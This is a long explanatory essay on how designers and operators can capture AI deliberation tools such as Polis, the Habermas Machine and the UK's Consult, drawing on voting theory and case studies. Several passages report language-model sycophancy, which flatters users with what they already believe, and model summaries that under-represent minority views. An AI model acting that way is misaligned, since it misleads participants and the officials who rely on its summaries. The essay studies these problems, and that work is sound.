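# How designers can capture AI tools for deliberation and coordination, and what can prevent it

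## What it means for designers to capture a deliberation or coordination tool

A deliberation tool is software that collects, summarises or combines what many people think, so that a group can form a common view or reach a decision. A coordination tool is software that helps separate parties find a deal, agree on it and keep it. Public bodies in Taiwan, Finland, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have used deliberation tools to consult citizens, and political movements, companies and campaign groups have used them too.

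Four examples show the range of deliberation and coordination tools. Polis, an open-source platform that became known through its use in Taiwan, shows participants short statements to agree with, disagree with or pass on, and groups participants who vote alike. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested on small groups in Britain, uses language models (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) to write a statement that people with different views can endorse. Community Notes, on the social network X, displays a user's explanatory note under a post when raters "with a diversity of viewpoint" find it helpful (*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, 2025). AI negotiation aids would draft wording that several parties could sign, such as a bill or an international regulation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic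 Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls this use more speculative than the others it discusses.

### The chain of choices

Before any of these systems can return a result, someone has to decide, in roughly this order, which question to ask and which answers to allow; who takes part; how to summarise what they say; which aggregation rule (the procedure that turns many individual opinions or rankings into one result) to apply; and what to train any language model on. Later, someone has to decide when to change these choices once people rely on the system. The designer is whoever settles a tool's questions, rules, training and prompts. The operator runs the tool from day to day and can change it. One organisation often does both.

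The fullest evidence on how much these decisions matter comes from Polis. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) uses the voting records of 119 Polis conversations, 6.9 million votes in all, to examine what shaped their output. The organisers, whom Polis calls conveners, wrote a median of 23 statements before anyone else voted. This is a form of agenda control, the power to decide which questions and options a group considers, and in what order. Conveners also decided who heard about a conversation. The largest one, with more than 33,000 participants, belonged to Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement that was asking its own early supporters what it should stand for, so the results cannot describe Germans in general.

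Later in the process, the developers' decisions shape the results. Polis looks for between two and five opinion groups, so it can never report just one. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 had two. A journalist who takes such a report as proof that the public has split into two camps may only be seeing the software's minimum. Polis also starts each calculation from the previous one. When Gelauff recomputed the groups for 112 conversations from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of them. Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed numbers are better, but a reader of the original report could not have known that they would be different.

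If a tool contains a language model, its designers can shape it through training. The makers of the Habermas Machine trained it with 2,110 people in Britain, whom they recruited through a crowd-sourcing platform and few of whom were over 65. Updates can matter as much as training. Until January 2018, Polis gave every statement the same chance of appearing next. Its developers then introduced a formula that favours statements people agree with. After ten votes, a statement with ten agreements has 121 times the weight of an otherwise equal statement with ten disagreements.

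Different organizations can control different parts of a deliberation tool. Before Japan's lower house election in 2026, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot to explain its proposals and collected more than 6,000 suggestions from voters. The party later published parts of the code, which contained a list of blocked terms. The chatbot ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which sets the model's limits. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers could not say whether the party knew about the blocked terms.

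### A hundred residents and one site

A small example shows why these tools have to depend on somebody's choices. One hundred residents must decide whether to put housing (H), a park (P) or a market (M) on an empty site. They rank the options as follows.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | H | P | M |
| 35 | P | M | H |
| 25 | M | H | P |

In pairwise votes, housing beats the park 65 to 35, because the groups of 40 and 25 both rank it higher. The park beats the market 75 to 25, with the support of the groups of 40 and 35. The market beats housing 60 to 40, with the support of the groups of 35 and 25. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle in which no option beats both of the others, even though each resident ranks the options consistently.

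The residents' opinions are complete and honest, but they do not determine a result without a procedure. Whoever chooses the procedure influences the outcome, whatever their intentions. Influence alone is therefore not capture, because that definition would include every town clerk who draws up an agenda.

### Influence and capture

Designers or operators therefore capture a tool only when they influence its results in ways that participants cannot see, have not accepted and cannot readily undo.

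A returning officer, who runs the election in a British constituency, rules on unclear ballot papers, and in a close seat those rulings can decide who wins. But this influence has none of the three marks of capture. Candidates and their agents watch the count. Parliament made the rules, and the parties stand for election under them. A candidate who suspects a mistake can ask for a recount and later take the result to court. If the officer secretly removed a bundle of ballots on the way to the count, the influence would have all three marks until somebody found out.

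A human facilitator is a harder case. In a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question, the facilitator decides who speaks next, paraphrases each contribution on a board and announces when the group seems to agree. Members watch this happen, and anyone who dislikes a paraphrase can object on the spot. Suppose the facilitator then writes up the group's conclusions alone. The members agreed to have the facilitator chair their discussion, but not to have them write the conclusions. They don't see how the wording is chosen, and they have dispersed by the time the text appears. Though still acting in good faith, the facilitator has moved from ordinary influence to something close to capture.

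Software that summarises is mostly in the position of the facilitator at home. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) gives two reasons for holding it to a higher standard than a person in that role. First, people can hold a human summariser to account for errors, but they can't hold a language model to account in the same way. Second, because each human can read only so much, the biases of many summarisers tend to cancel out, whereas one model may carry the same bias into every consultation that uses it. *Agora* (2026), a paper on a tool for teaching people to find consensus, notes that earlier work on Polis and language models raised "excessive concentration of interpretive power" as a concern.

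Capture requires all three marks. Influence that people can see, but never accepted and cannot undo, is imposition, which may be worse than capture, though people at least know what to protest against. It is also not capture if participants agree to leave something hidden, such as the signals a platform uses to catch fake accounts. A hidden bias that nobody authorised, but that anyone affected could easily reverse, is closer to a software fault. Whether people can undo the influence matters most when it is hard to make visible. Contestability is the ability of affected people to challenge a result or a rule and have it changed, and *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) reports the argument that people can contest a decision without fully understanding how the system reached it.

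Moderation on Polis is a borderline case of capture. Of the 115 conversations whose policy Gelauff could establish, 59 used the strict setting, in which no participant's statement appears until the convener approves it. The platform does not tell participants whether the convener approved or rejected their statement, so someone whose statement never appears has no stated decision to appeal. Whether participants have accepted this arrangement depends on what the convener told them beforehand, and Gelauff advises conveners to settle and document their policy before they start.

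### Three routes to capture

An operator who wants a particular result can deliberately capture a tool by rejecting unwelcome statements, replacing the aggregation rule, or rewording the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a language model, which users usually do not see). It is difficult for outsiders to establish how often this happens, but Gelauff's records allow one indirect test. Across 112 conversations, conveners rejected 16,926 participant statements and approved 14,200, although a few large conversations account for much of that total. If conveners had been suppressing popular but inconvenient views, the rejected statements would probably have drawn plenty of agreement while they were still visible. They drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements, mostly because more people passed on them, which looks more like tidying than censorship.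 However, the test covers only the 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes, so it cannot detect suppression of statements that conveners removed before anyone saw them.

A deliberation tool can drift towards capture without anyone planning it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes how social networks that live on advertising came to amplify divisive posts because such posts kept people scrolling. A deliberation tool could drift similarly through sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they already believe. In experiments the paper cites, participants judged a chatbot that agreed with them to be unbiased and one that disagreed with them to be biased, though the two were equally slanted in opposite directions. An operator who tunes each new version on user satisfaction would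 therefore move towards flattering summaries without choosing to. Political pressure can work the same way. If a ministry renews a supplier's contract every year, the supplier can learn which reports the ministry likes without being given instructions.

The last route to capture is a bias that nobody chose. Researchers whom Wichers cites presented five major chatbots with simulated left-leaning voters and asked for voting advice in the Japanese election. All five consistently recommended the Japanese Communist Party, even though more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. The chatbots could read that party's website and newspaper freely, while most major Japanese news outlets had blocked the programs that collect text for AI systems. No one at the AI companies, the newspapers or the party intended this advice. In a smaller example, a bug in Polis switched off the formula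 that decides which statement a participant sees next, so from March 2025 to July 2026 the platform chose among statements roughly evenly.

Such a bias can make the mechanism itself steer the group. Suppose that a mediator model, a language model that writes summaries, statements or proposed deals on a group's behalf, misreads people who write in non-standard English more often than it misreads others. Tessler and colleagues identify this as a real risk. Its draft will then reflect what those people meant a little less accurately. The group then discusses the draft, so the next round starts from a biased text. Some of the misread members may see that their view is missing, conclude that hardly anyone shares it, and soften it. If the developers later train the model on the group's votes, the training will favor drafts of this kind because they were popular. All of this can happen even if the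 aggregation rule is entirely fair and nobody intends the result.

There is little evidence that this whole sequence happens in practice. Tessler and colleagues report that an analysis of the Habermas Machine found no statistical relationship between bias in its statements and changes in participants' beliefs. However, that was one system, working with groups of up to five. There is stronger evidence for individual steps. Research cited by Enríquez and colleagues found that summaries by language models systematically under-represent minority views and vary with the order of the contributions.

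A bias that nobody intended can still be capture, because the definition depends on influence rather than motive. Designers chose the training data, only operators can replace the model, and participants cannot see or undo the bias any more easily than if someone had planned it. An operator who discovers such a bias and leaves it in place has begun to steer participants deliberately.

### Critics and advocates

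Farrell and Han, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that the trouble starts before any particular tool goes wrong. They object that much of this work treats politics as a brief meeting of disinterested individuals who reason together and disperse, which they regard as an attempt to "scrub power relations from democracy". They argue that people come to politics as members of groups with interests, and that compromises last when the parties expect to meet again. Their example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural organisers. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious and many of its Muslim and rural members approved. The coalition held together because its leaders had spent years negotiating with one another, which even a well-drafted statement of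 common ground could not have replaced. In 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social legislation.

Lazar and Manuali argue that people who lose a majority vote have a reason to accept the result because they have seen how the votes produced it. When a language model writes the consensus statement, nobody can reproduce the steps, or even rule out outside interference. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, urges caution on similar grounds, because others should be able to replicate a democratic decision easily. Lazar and Manuali also doubt how much the favourable experiments prove. Participants mostly discussed matters that did not affect their own interests, in conditions like those of a jury room, whereas real politics involves inequalities of money and power that better summaries don't change.

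Advocates compare these tools with the processes they would replace. Enríquez and colleagues point out that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and shut out shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. Citizens' assemblies typically seat only 50 to 200 people, while written consultations attract more submissions than officials can use. Tessler and colleagues add that well-resourced groups can dominate even carefully structured consultations. If software can read thousands of contributions, translate them and let people take part from home, it might correct existing distortions. Enríquez and colleagues concede that the evidence shows parts of this working in carefully designed settings, but not yet reliably across deployments.

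Both sides appeal to the same case. American doctors, patients and donor families argued for many years over the formula that allocates donated kidneys, and arrived at one that most of them could accept. Tessler and colleagues admire the outcome but regret that it took 20 years, and they would like technology to deliver such guidance sooner. Farrell and Han, who say the argument lasted a decade, think those years turned the opposing parties into a public that could live with a compromise. The two sides disagree about whether slowness is a drawback of deliberation or part of how it works, and testing a tool's accuracy cannot settle that.

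The camps disagree less about where the tools belong. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions but welcome them in the wider public conversation, and Enríquez and colleagues adopt the same division. They also prefer software that finds agreement among things people have written to software that writes a consensus for them, as the Habermas Machine does. Farrell and Han call the Habermas Machine genuinely new and accept that it might help organised groups find common purpose.

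Wider participation does not by itself protect against capture. When confident speakers dominate a town hall, the others present can see it and resent it. When a tool's summary leaves out someone's view, that person may never find out. A tool could therefore bring in ten times as many residents as a public meeting and still leave them less able to tell who shaped the result.

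## Choosing the question and the options

Political scientists studied agenda control long before deliberation software existed. They disagreed about how much it can influence outcomes and how an outsider could prove that someone had used it.

### Issues that never reach the table

Around 1960, American scholars were arguing about who ran their cities. Robert Dahl studied New Haven by examining the decisions the city had taken and noting who had started or blocked proposals. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method overlooks anyone who stops a matter from coming up for decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called this practice "nondecision-making", in which people with power limit decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

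New Haven had a citizens' commission that never vetoed anything the mayor proposed. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was close to powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might be so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. They also thought that a dominant group may not know it is dominant, because nobody has ever seriously challenged it. Dahl's answer to claims of hidden influence was that they still have to be tested against concrete decisions, which is fair but hard to do.

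An auditor who has every vote from a Polis conversation faces the same problem as Dahl. The log contains the statements that won support, and perhaps those the convener rejected, but not subjects that the convener never raised and participants assumed were off limits. One partial check is to ask some people an open question before they see any statements, and compare their answers with what the convener wrote.

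A government may adopt most of citizens' recommendations without being influenced by them. Bachrach and Baratz point out that if a president sends Congress only bills it will like, their passage doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, a ministry that asks citizens only about measures it already favours can truthfully report that it accepted nearly everything they said.

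### One proposal against the status quo

Agenda control also works when everyone can see the question and vote freely on it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body that puts a single budget to a referendum. If voters reject it, spending falls back to a level that the law has already fixed. The body wants the largest budget it can get, though its motive need not be cynical. The paper's example is a school superintendent who sincerely believes in schools.

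Suppose the median voter, who has as many people wanting to spend more as less, would like to spend 60. The fall-back if a proposal fails is 20. Preferences are symmetric, so a voter minds spending 10 too much as much as spending 10 too little. The median voter therefore accepts any proposal up to 100, which is as far from 60 as 20 is. At exactly 100 this voter is indifferent, and the model counts indifferent voters as a yes. Everyone who wants more than 60 is closer to 100 than to 20 and also votes yes, so 100 passes. At 101 the median voter joins everyone who wants less than 60 in voting no, and the proposal fails.

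In general, if the median is *m* and the fall-back *q* is below it, the proposer can get up to 2*m* − *q*. With a median of 60, the limit is 80 if the fall-back is 40 and 120 if it is zero. If the fall-back is already 60 or more, no increase can pass. The proposer therefore gains from a bad status quo. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off if the law lets the body spend something without asking them. An agency free to spend 40 on its own authority could win only 80 in a referendum, whereas one that can spend only 20 without a vote could win 100.

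The fall-back may have little to do with present needs. In Oregon, school boards needed voters' approval for any budget above a statutory amount, which grew by 6 per cent a year from a base tied to each district's spending in 1916.

The model assumes that everyone votes and that the proposer knows what voters want, and few conveners know that much. But deliberation tools often have the same structure. A group that has given up two weekends is asked to approve one drafted statement. Most members will want to avoid going home with nothing if they reject it, so they may approve a draft far from what they would have written. The remedy is to let somebody else make a proposal. If any voter could put 60 on the ballot against 100, everyone who wants less than 80 would prefer 60, and it would win.

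### The order of the votes

With more than two options, the voting order can decide the result. Among the hundred residents, majority preferences form a cycle, with housing (H) beating the park (P), the park beating the market (M), and the market beating housing. Suppose the council holds two votes, and the winner of the first faces the remaining option in the second.

| First vote | Remaining option | Result if residents vote for what they prefer each time | Result if residents look ahead |
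|---|---|---|---|
| H against P | M | M | P |
| P against M | H | H | M |
| H against M | P | P | H |

In the third column, the option held back until the final vote always wins. A council that wanted a market would first put housing against the park. Housing would win, and the market would then beat it.

The last column shows what happens when residents know the whole order and think one step ahead. In the first row, they can see that the market would beat housing in the second vote but lose to the park, so choosing housing in the first vote would lead to the market. The 40 residents who most want housing prefer the park to the market, so they vote for the park instead of housing, and it wins. Thinking ahead defeats this plan, but each order still leads to a different result. A council that expected residents to think ahead would choose the order in the second row to get its market.

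According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, strategic voters reduce an agenda setter's power in the simplest kind of agenda, but the setter regains influence when the possible agendas include the more varied kinds that legislatures use.

Real choices often have far more than three options, and someone has to break them into smaller questions. Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft at a single meeting. Early discussions had narrowed the field from hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda, and drew one up that led the club to a fleet they favoured. They then tested this on laboratory committees, paying members according to which option won so that they knew each member's preferences. In *A Model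 of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) they concluded that "within a range of circumstances" it seems possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but said that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

The residents can be steered in this way too. Suppose the council first asks, "Should we build on the site?" Those who want housing or a market win 65 to 35, and the market beats housing in the second vote. If the council instead opens with "Should the site be a market?", 75 say no, and housing then beats the park. If it opens with "Should the site be housing?", 60 say no, and the park wins the second vote. Each question is reasonable, and a resident who heard only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

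Participants in experiments don't seem to notice either. In Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, a designer could move groups' decisions towards his own preferences through subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules, and the participants thought the procedure was fair. A satisfaction survey at the end of a consultation is therefore poor evidence that nobody steered it.

### How far a patient agenda setter can go

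In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved a result about questions with several dimensions, such as how much to spend and where. Under fairly weak assumptions, a chain of majority votes on such questions can generally lead from almost any starting point to almost any other, including outcomes that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

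For example, three partners share a grant of 100, split 40, 30 and 30. Only the chair can make proposals. The chair first suggests 0, 45 and 45, with the rest going to administration. The second and third partners gain, so it passes two to one. The chair then suggests 5, 50 and 0, and the first and second partners vote for it. Finally, the chair suggests 10, 0 and 5, and the first and third partners vote for it. Each proposal won a majority, but all three partners now have less than they started with. If any of them could propose returning to the original split, all three would vote for it.

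*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what a setter needs in order to do this on a large scale. The setter must know everyone's preferences, control the order of the votes, and be free to hold as many votes as the plan requires. Voters must act on tiny differences between options, and they must not look ahead, which is easiest to ensure when the setter reveals one proposal at a time. If the rules make the status quo enter last, as the rules of Anglo-American parliaments normally do, the setter can do no better than pick a favourite from the options that beat the status quo, as in the Romer and Rosenthal case.

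Feld and colleagues also found that the voters' positions limit the setter's power. On a map of what each voter most wants, a median line is one with no more than half the voters on either side. If all the median lines crossed at one point, that point would beat every alternative, but they rarely do. The smallest circle that touches them all is called the yolk. The smaller the yolk, the longer and less plausible the series of votes a setter needs to move a group away from the centre. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

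That is reassuring about committees of people, who would tire of voting, but software weakens some of the limits. A platform on which participants have voted on dozens of statements holds a fair estimate of their preferences, and a mediator model can produce a new draft in seconds. A group could therefore go through many rounds of revision, comparing each draft only with the last. This possibility, though not a documented practice, is a good reason to keep the earlier drafts on the ballot.

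### The French Citizens' Convention on Climate

The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, the best-documented large mini-public, shows how much the people who commission one settle beforehand. President Emmanuel Macron announced it on 25 April 2019, at the end of a national debate (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020, *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*). The Convention's website gives the single question put to its 150 members: how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2030, compared with 1990, "in a spirit of social justice". The words "at least" let members aim higher, but anyone who thought the target too costly could argue only about how to meet it.

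Thierry Pech of the think tank Terra Nova and the climate negotiator Laurence Tubiana led the governance committee that ran the process. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) hosted the Convention and published the committee's membership. The ecology minister named two members. One had helped prepare the Convention as a political adviser in the ministry, and the other headed the ministry's department for reducing greenhouse gases. Citizens were to join the committee later.

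According to the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Programme des 4 5 et 6 octobre* (2019), members spent part of the first weekend hearing about the obstacles to climate policy from a trade union leader, a climate campaigner, the head of the company that runs the Paris airports, and the ecology minister. The speakers represented a fairly wide spread of interests, but the members did not choose them. Lawyers also attended to help members put their ideas into legal form.

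The polling firm Harris Interactive drew more than 250,000 telephone numbers to find 150 volunteers. In a statement that CESE published, Pech and Tubiana said they wanted the Convention to be a France in miniature. Researchers tested this by comparing members with 1,003 people surveyed outside the Convention. Giraudet (2024), an economist who led the team observing the debates, reports that members were "pretty much" greener than the public and not really more left-wing. He notes that taking part was voluntary. People who care little about the climate had less reason to give up seven weekends.

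The members considered 150 proposals and submitted 149. Of these, 148 won at least 85 per cent approval, and the other, a lower motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, won about 60 per cent. The members may have reached this near-unanimity through discussion, or the process may have made dissent awkward. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), an early abstract by the observers, tends to support the second explanation. It describes a strong emphasis on consensus that left little room for dissent.

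Their full study, *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), is more favourable. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, reports that the steering bodies had significant input without impairing the citizens' "agency, creativity and freedom of choice". The observers sat in the room for months, so this finding deserves weight as an account of the debates. It has less bearing on the question and the target, which were fixed before the members arrived. The study also found that the Convention failed to win significant support among the wider public.

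Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without a filter", to a referendum, to Parliament or straight into regulation. CESE's *Après 8 mois de travail, la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020) records that the members delivered them on 21 June 2020. In his first reply, eight days later, he set aside three, including the speed limit and a tax on dividends. Ministers then wrote the climate bill that Parliament passed in 2021, and the members had no vote on its text. At a closing session in February 2021, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that citizens' assemblies need a firmer commitment about what happens to their proposals. Because the promise was public, anyone could see that the government had broken it, so this was imposition rather than capture.

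### The AI companies' own consultations

Companies that make language models have also begun to consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to use Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot. The organisers wrote the first statements, and participants could add their own. Anthropic's researchers turned the widely supported statements into a list of principles, trained an experimental model on it, and compared that model with one trained on the company's own list. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

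Meta took a more closed approach in its Community Forums, which it ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In 2023 it brought together about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. The participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts, but they rated proposals the organisers had written. OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test methods of public input. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers, compared their judgements with its written rules for model behaviour, and decided for itself which differences to act on.

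In all of these, the company chose the topic and the countries, and kept the final decision. It asked people how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should build a more capable one, when to release it, or who should be able to stop it. Rose (2026), who worked on Meta's programme, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that it has since grown into a consortium of companies, which still asks people around the world how firms should design AI.

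Rose supports these exercises but concedes that many early ones were treated as "nice to have" and were cut off from the decisions that mattered. In his model, the public would set values and priorities, while experts would put them into practice and handle issues "beyond public view", such as national security. The weak point is who decides which issues belong in that category, since a company that can do so has exactly the power Bachrach and Baratz describe. Rose does suggest a standing council that could move from giving input to exercising oversight. Hélène Landemore (2026), a political theorist who observed the French Convention, goes further on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. She argues that decisions about AI's purpose and limits should not rest only with officials, experts and the companies, and she proposes public deliberation on a global scale.

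Companies can reasonably argue that a thousand people cannot assess confidential evidence about an unreleased model in a weekend. An honest narrow question is also better than a broad one whose answer nobody will use. But the answers to a narrow question don't give a company permission for anything beyond it. If people have only said how a chatbot should handle medical questions, the company cannot claim that they approved the chatbot.

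### What a commissioner can settle in advance

Whoever commissions a consultation can decide who may add options, and the Romer and Rosenthal example suggests that even one rival proposal can take away most of the drafter's advantage. When anyone can add options, long lists fill up with duplicates and abuse, which is why so many Polis conveners screen statements. A middle course is to put any option on the ballot once a fixed number of participants back it, and to publish the reason for each refusal. Some permanent citizens' councils go further and choose their own subjects.

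Offering "none of these" helps only if the commissioner says what will happen when it wins. If things stay as they are, the option is the same as the old fall-back of 20, and the drafter can still get 100. If the drafter has to try again, voters can reject a bad proposal without having to accept the fall-back. But repeated redrafting also lets a setter lead a group step by step, as the chair did with the grant. The commissioner should therefore limit the number of rounds and include every earlier draft in the last vote.

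A commissioner can publish how many people the recruiters approached and how many refused, and can survey the members' opinions on the first day and compare them with the general public's. Volunteers can meet quotas for age, sex and region and still have unusually green views. Recruiters can also hold back the topic until people have agreed to come, though people must then commit without knowing what they will discuss.

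Some features of a deliberation should make an auditor look harder. The question may ask how to do something when the public dispute is about whether to do it. All the options may lie on the same side of the status quo, or the organisers may ask for one vote on a bundle of measures that people would judge differently one by one. The body that will receive the recommendations may have picked the speakers, or the organisers may reveal each vote only after the previous one has finished. None of these proves bad faith, and the French Convention had at least two. A useful next step is to ask the most likely opponent of the expected result to write a second version of the question, and to give each version to half of the participants.

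## Summarising, rewriting and explaining what people say

Even if the question is fair and the votes are counted correctly, any of the other steps can bias the result. Organisers write the opening statements, decide which of the participants' own statements to publish, and choose, or let software choose, who sees which statements. A person or a program then summarises the result. On some platforms, a language model also edits people's messages before they post them, or explains them to readers afterwards.

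### Wording before the summary

Suppose the council with the empty site opens its consultation with the statement "The site should provide homes for local families." Some of the 35 residents who rank housing last might agree, since few people like to vote against homes for families and the statement leaves out the park they would lose. "The council should build flats on the last open land nearby" could describe the same plan and would probably win fewer votes. A statement can also join two claims, such as "The council should build homes here and keep the rents low." A resident who wants low rents but no homes on this site can't express that view by agreeing or disagreeing, and agreement from anyone else doesn't show which claim they support.

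Opening statements matter more than later ones because participants see them before anyone else has written anything. On Polis, they also help determine how participants are divided into opinion groups. If most of the opening statements are about parking, the report may well describe a public split over parking.

Moderators can bias the result through the wording they keep, even if they treat every opinion alike. Suppose twelve residents object to a tall building in different words, and the moderator keeps one version and rejects the rest as duplicates. If the surviving version is the angriest, residents who share the worry but dislike the tone will pass on it, and the objection will look like a fringe view. Polis favours statements people agree with when it chooses which to show next, so it would then show this one to fewer people. A moderator can limit the damage by linking each rejected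 duplicate to the statement that replaced it, so that its author can complain if the two don't mean the same thing.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, so checking each sentence for errors won't reveal the problem. Among the hundred residents, housing, the park and the market each beat one rival and lose to the other. A summary with room for only one of these results favours whichever option it shows winning. Vague quantities also let the writer mislead, since "some residents were worried" can mean five people or forty-five.

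Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, measured how well language models choose what to include in a summary. They asked ten questions and recruited 300 people in the United States to answer each one in their own words. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five models wrote 750 summaries of the answers, and six new people judged each summary. They first wrote down their own opinion on the question, then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their view, how much useful information it held, how balanced it was, and whether they would want policymakers to rely on it.

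That produced 4,500 sets of ratings, far too few to grade every model's summary against every comment. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary, and used it to score 18 language models. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's actual ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best general-purpose language model they tried as a judge reached about 0.20. The trained judge is therefore much better than the usual method of asking a chatbot to grade summaries, but it is still imprecise. It was weakest at ranking models on how well their summaries reflected people's views, which matters most here.

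The 18 models scored between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved as the models received more comments, up to about 100, and then levelled off. A commissioner who feeds in thousands of comments should not assume that the model uses them all.

To study minority opinions, Zhu and colleagues put two of the questions to 1,000 new people each and also asked them whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries reflected the views of people who said they were in the minority less well than those of everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on the question about President Trump's tariffs and was about 0.02 on the one about how AI had changed people's lives. One point on the readers' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so these gaps are worth about two-thirds and one-sixth of a point.

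They then extended the comparison to all ten questions, using software to flag the comments least like the others. The gap averaged 0.036, or about 0.3 of a rating point. When they picked the same number of comments at random, it fell to 0.001. The average ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models, so a commissioner cannot expect to remove the problem by switching supplier.

Part of this gap may be reasonable. A short summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will always serve small groups worse than large ones. People who call their opinion unusual may be wrong, and some of the comments that the software flagged may have been off topic. But the number of people who hold a view is a poor guide to what officials need to know. If one resident in a thousand points out that the site floods every winter, that comment may matter more than 400 comments asking for housing.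 People who read only the summary would never learn that anyone had raised it.

Evidence for an effect of input order is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues warn in their abstract that the order of comments can bias a summary, and Enríquez and colleagues repeat the point, but the test in Zhu and colleagues' appendix doesn't support it. Two models summarised the first 500 and then all 1,000 comments on the tariff and AI questions, and the researchers checked whether comments in some positions fared better than others. They found no consistent pattern and concluded that position was not a major source of bias in their setting. They did not test whether shuffling the same comments would noticeably change the summary, but an operator can check this by running the model again on the shuffled comments.

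### Sorting comments for government

The UK government's Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool that reads the answers to a consultation question, proposes a list of themes, and assigns each answer to one or more of them. This is a narrower task than writing a summary, and it produces labels and counts that officials can check.

Consult had its first live trial on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. According to DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, Consult identified themes for six open questions, Scottish officials checked and refined them, and the tool then sorted the responses. Because this was a first use, officials also reviewed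 every response by hand. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, judged the tool "generally good" at the sorting, though they work for the incubator that built it. Digital Government Hub's summary of their report, also titled *Consult Evaluation*, gives an F1 score of 0.76 and a negligible effect on how the themes ranked.

An F1 score combines two kinds of error, the labels a tool misses and the labels it wrongly adds. If officials attach 100 labels to a set of responses, the tool also attaches 100, and 76 of them match, the score is 0.76. The tool has missed 24 labels and added 24 that the officials did not use. If the errors fall evenly across themes, they do little harm. But suppose 40 people out of 2,000 write that islanders have no licensed clinic within reach, and the tool files half of these responses under "cost". The theme ranks near the bottom with either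 40 or 20 responses, so a check on rankings would not reveal the error, although half the people who raised the problem are missing from its count.

Comparing the tool's labels with officials' labels won't catch a theme that is missing from the list they share. If the tool never proposes the theme and the officials who refine its list don't notice, they and the tool will all sort the responses without it, and their agreement will stay high. Officials can guard against this by reading a random sample of responses before they see the tool's list.

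Consult's largest reported job was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales. The call for evidence ran from 27 February to 23 April 2025 and drew over 50,000 responses, according to the commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence*. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240. Officials credited it with speeding up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, and called it at least as accurate and reliable as people, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

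The evidence for that claim is in MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025). The AI tool, Consult, agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. These figures measure different things, because on each response the tool could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

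If agreement means giving the same answer, a fairer comparison is possible. Out of 100 responses, the two groups agree on 55 and differ on 45, and the tool matches at least one group on 83. The tool's average agreement with a single group is lowest if those 83 include all 45 disputed responses, where it can match only one group. It then matches both groups on the other 38, which makes 121 matches out of 200 comparisons, or about 60 per cent. Its agreement is highest if the 83 include all 55 agreed responses and 28 disputed ones, which makes 138 matches out of 200, or 69 per cent. The groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time, so the government's claim holds up on this measure, but by a much smaller margin than the published figures suggest.

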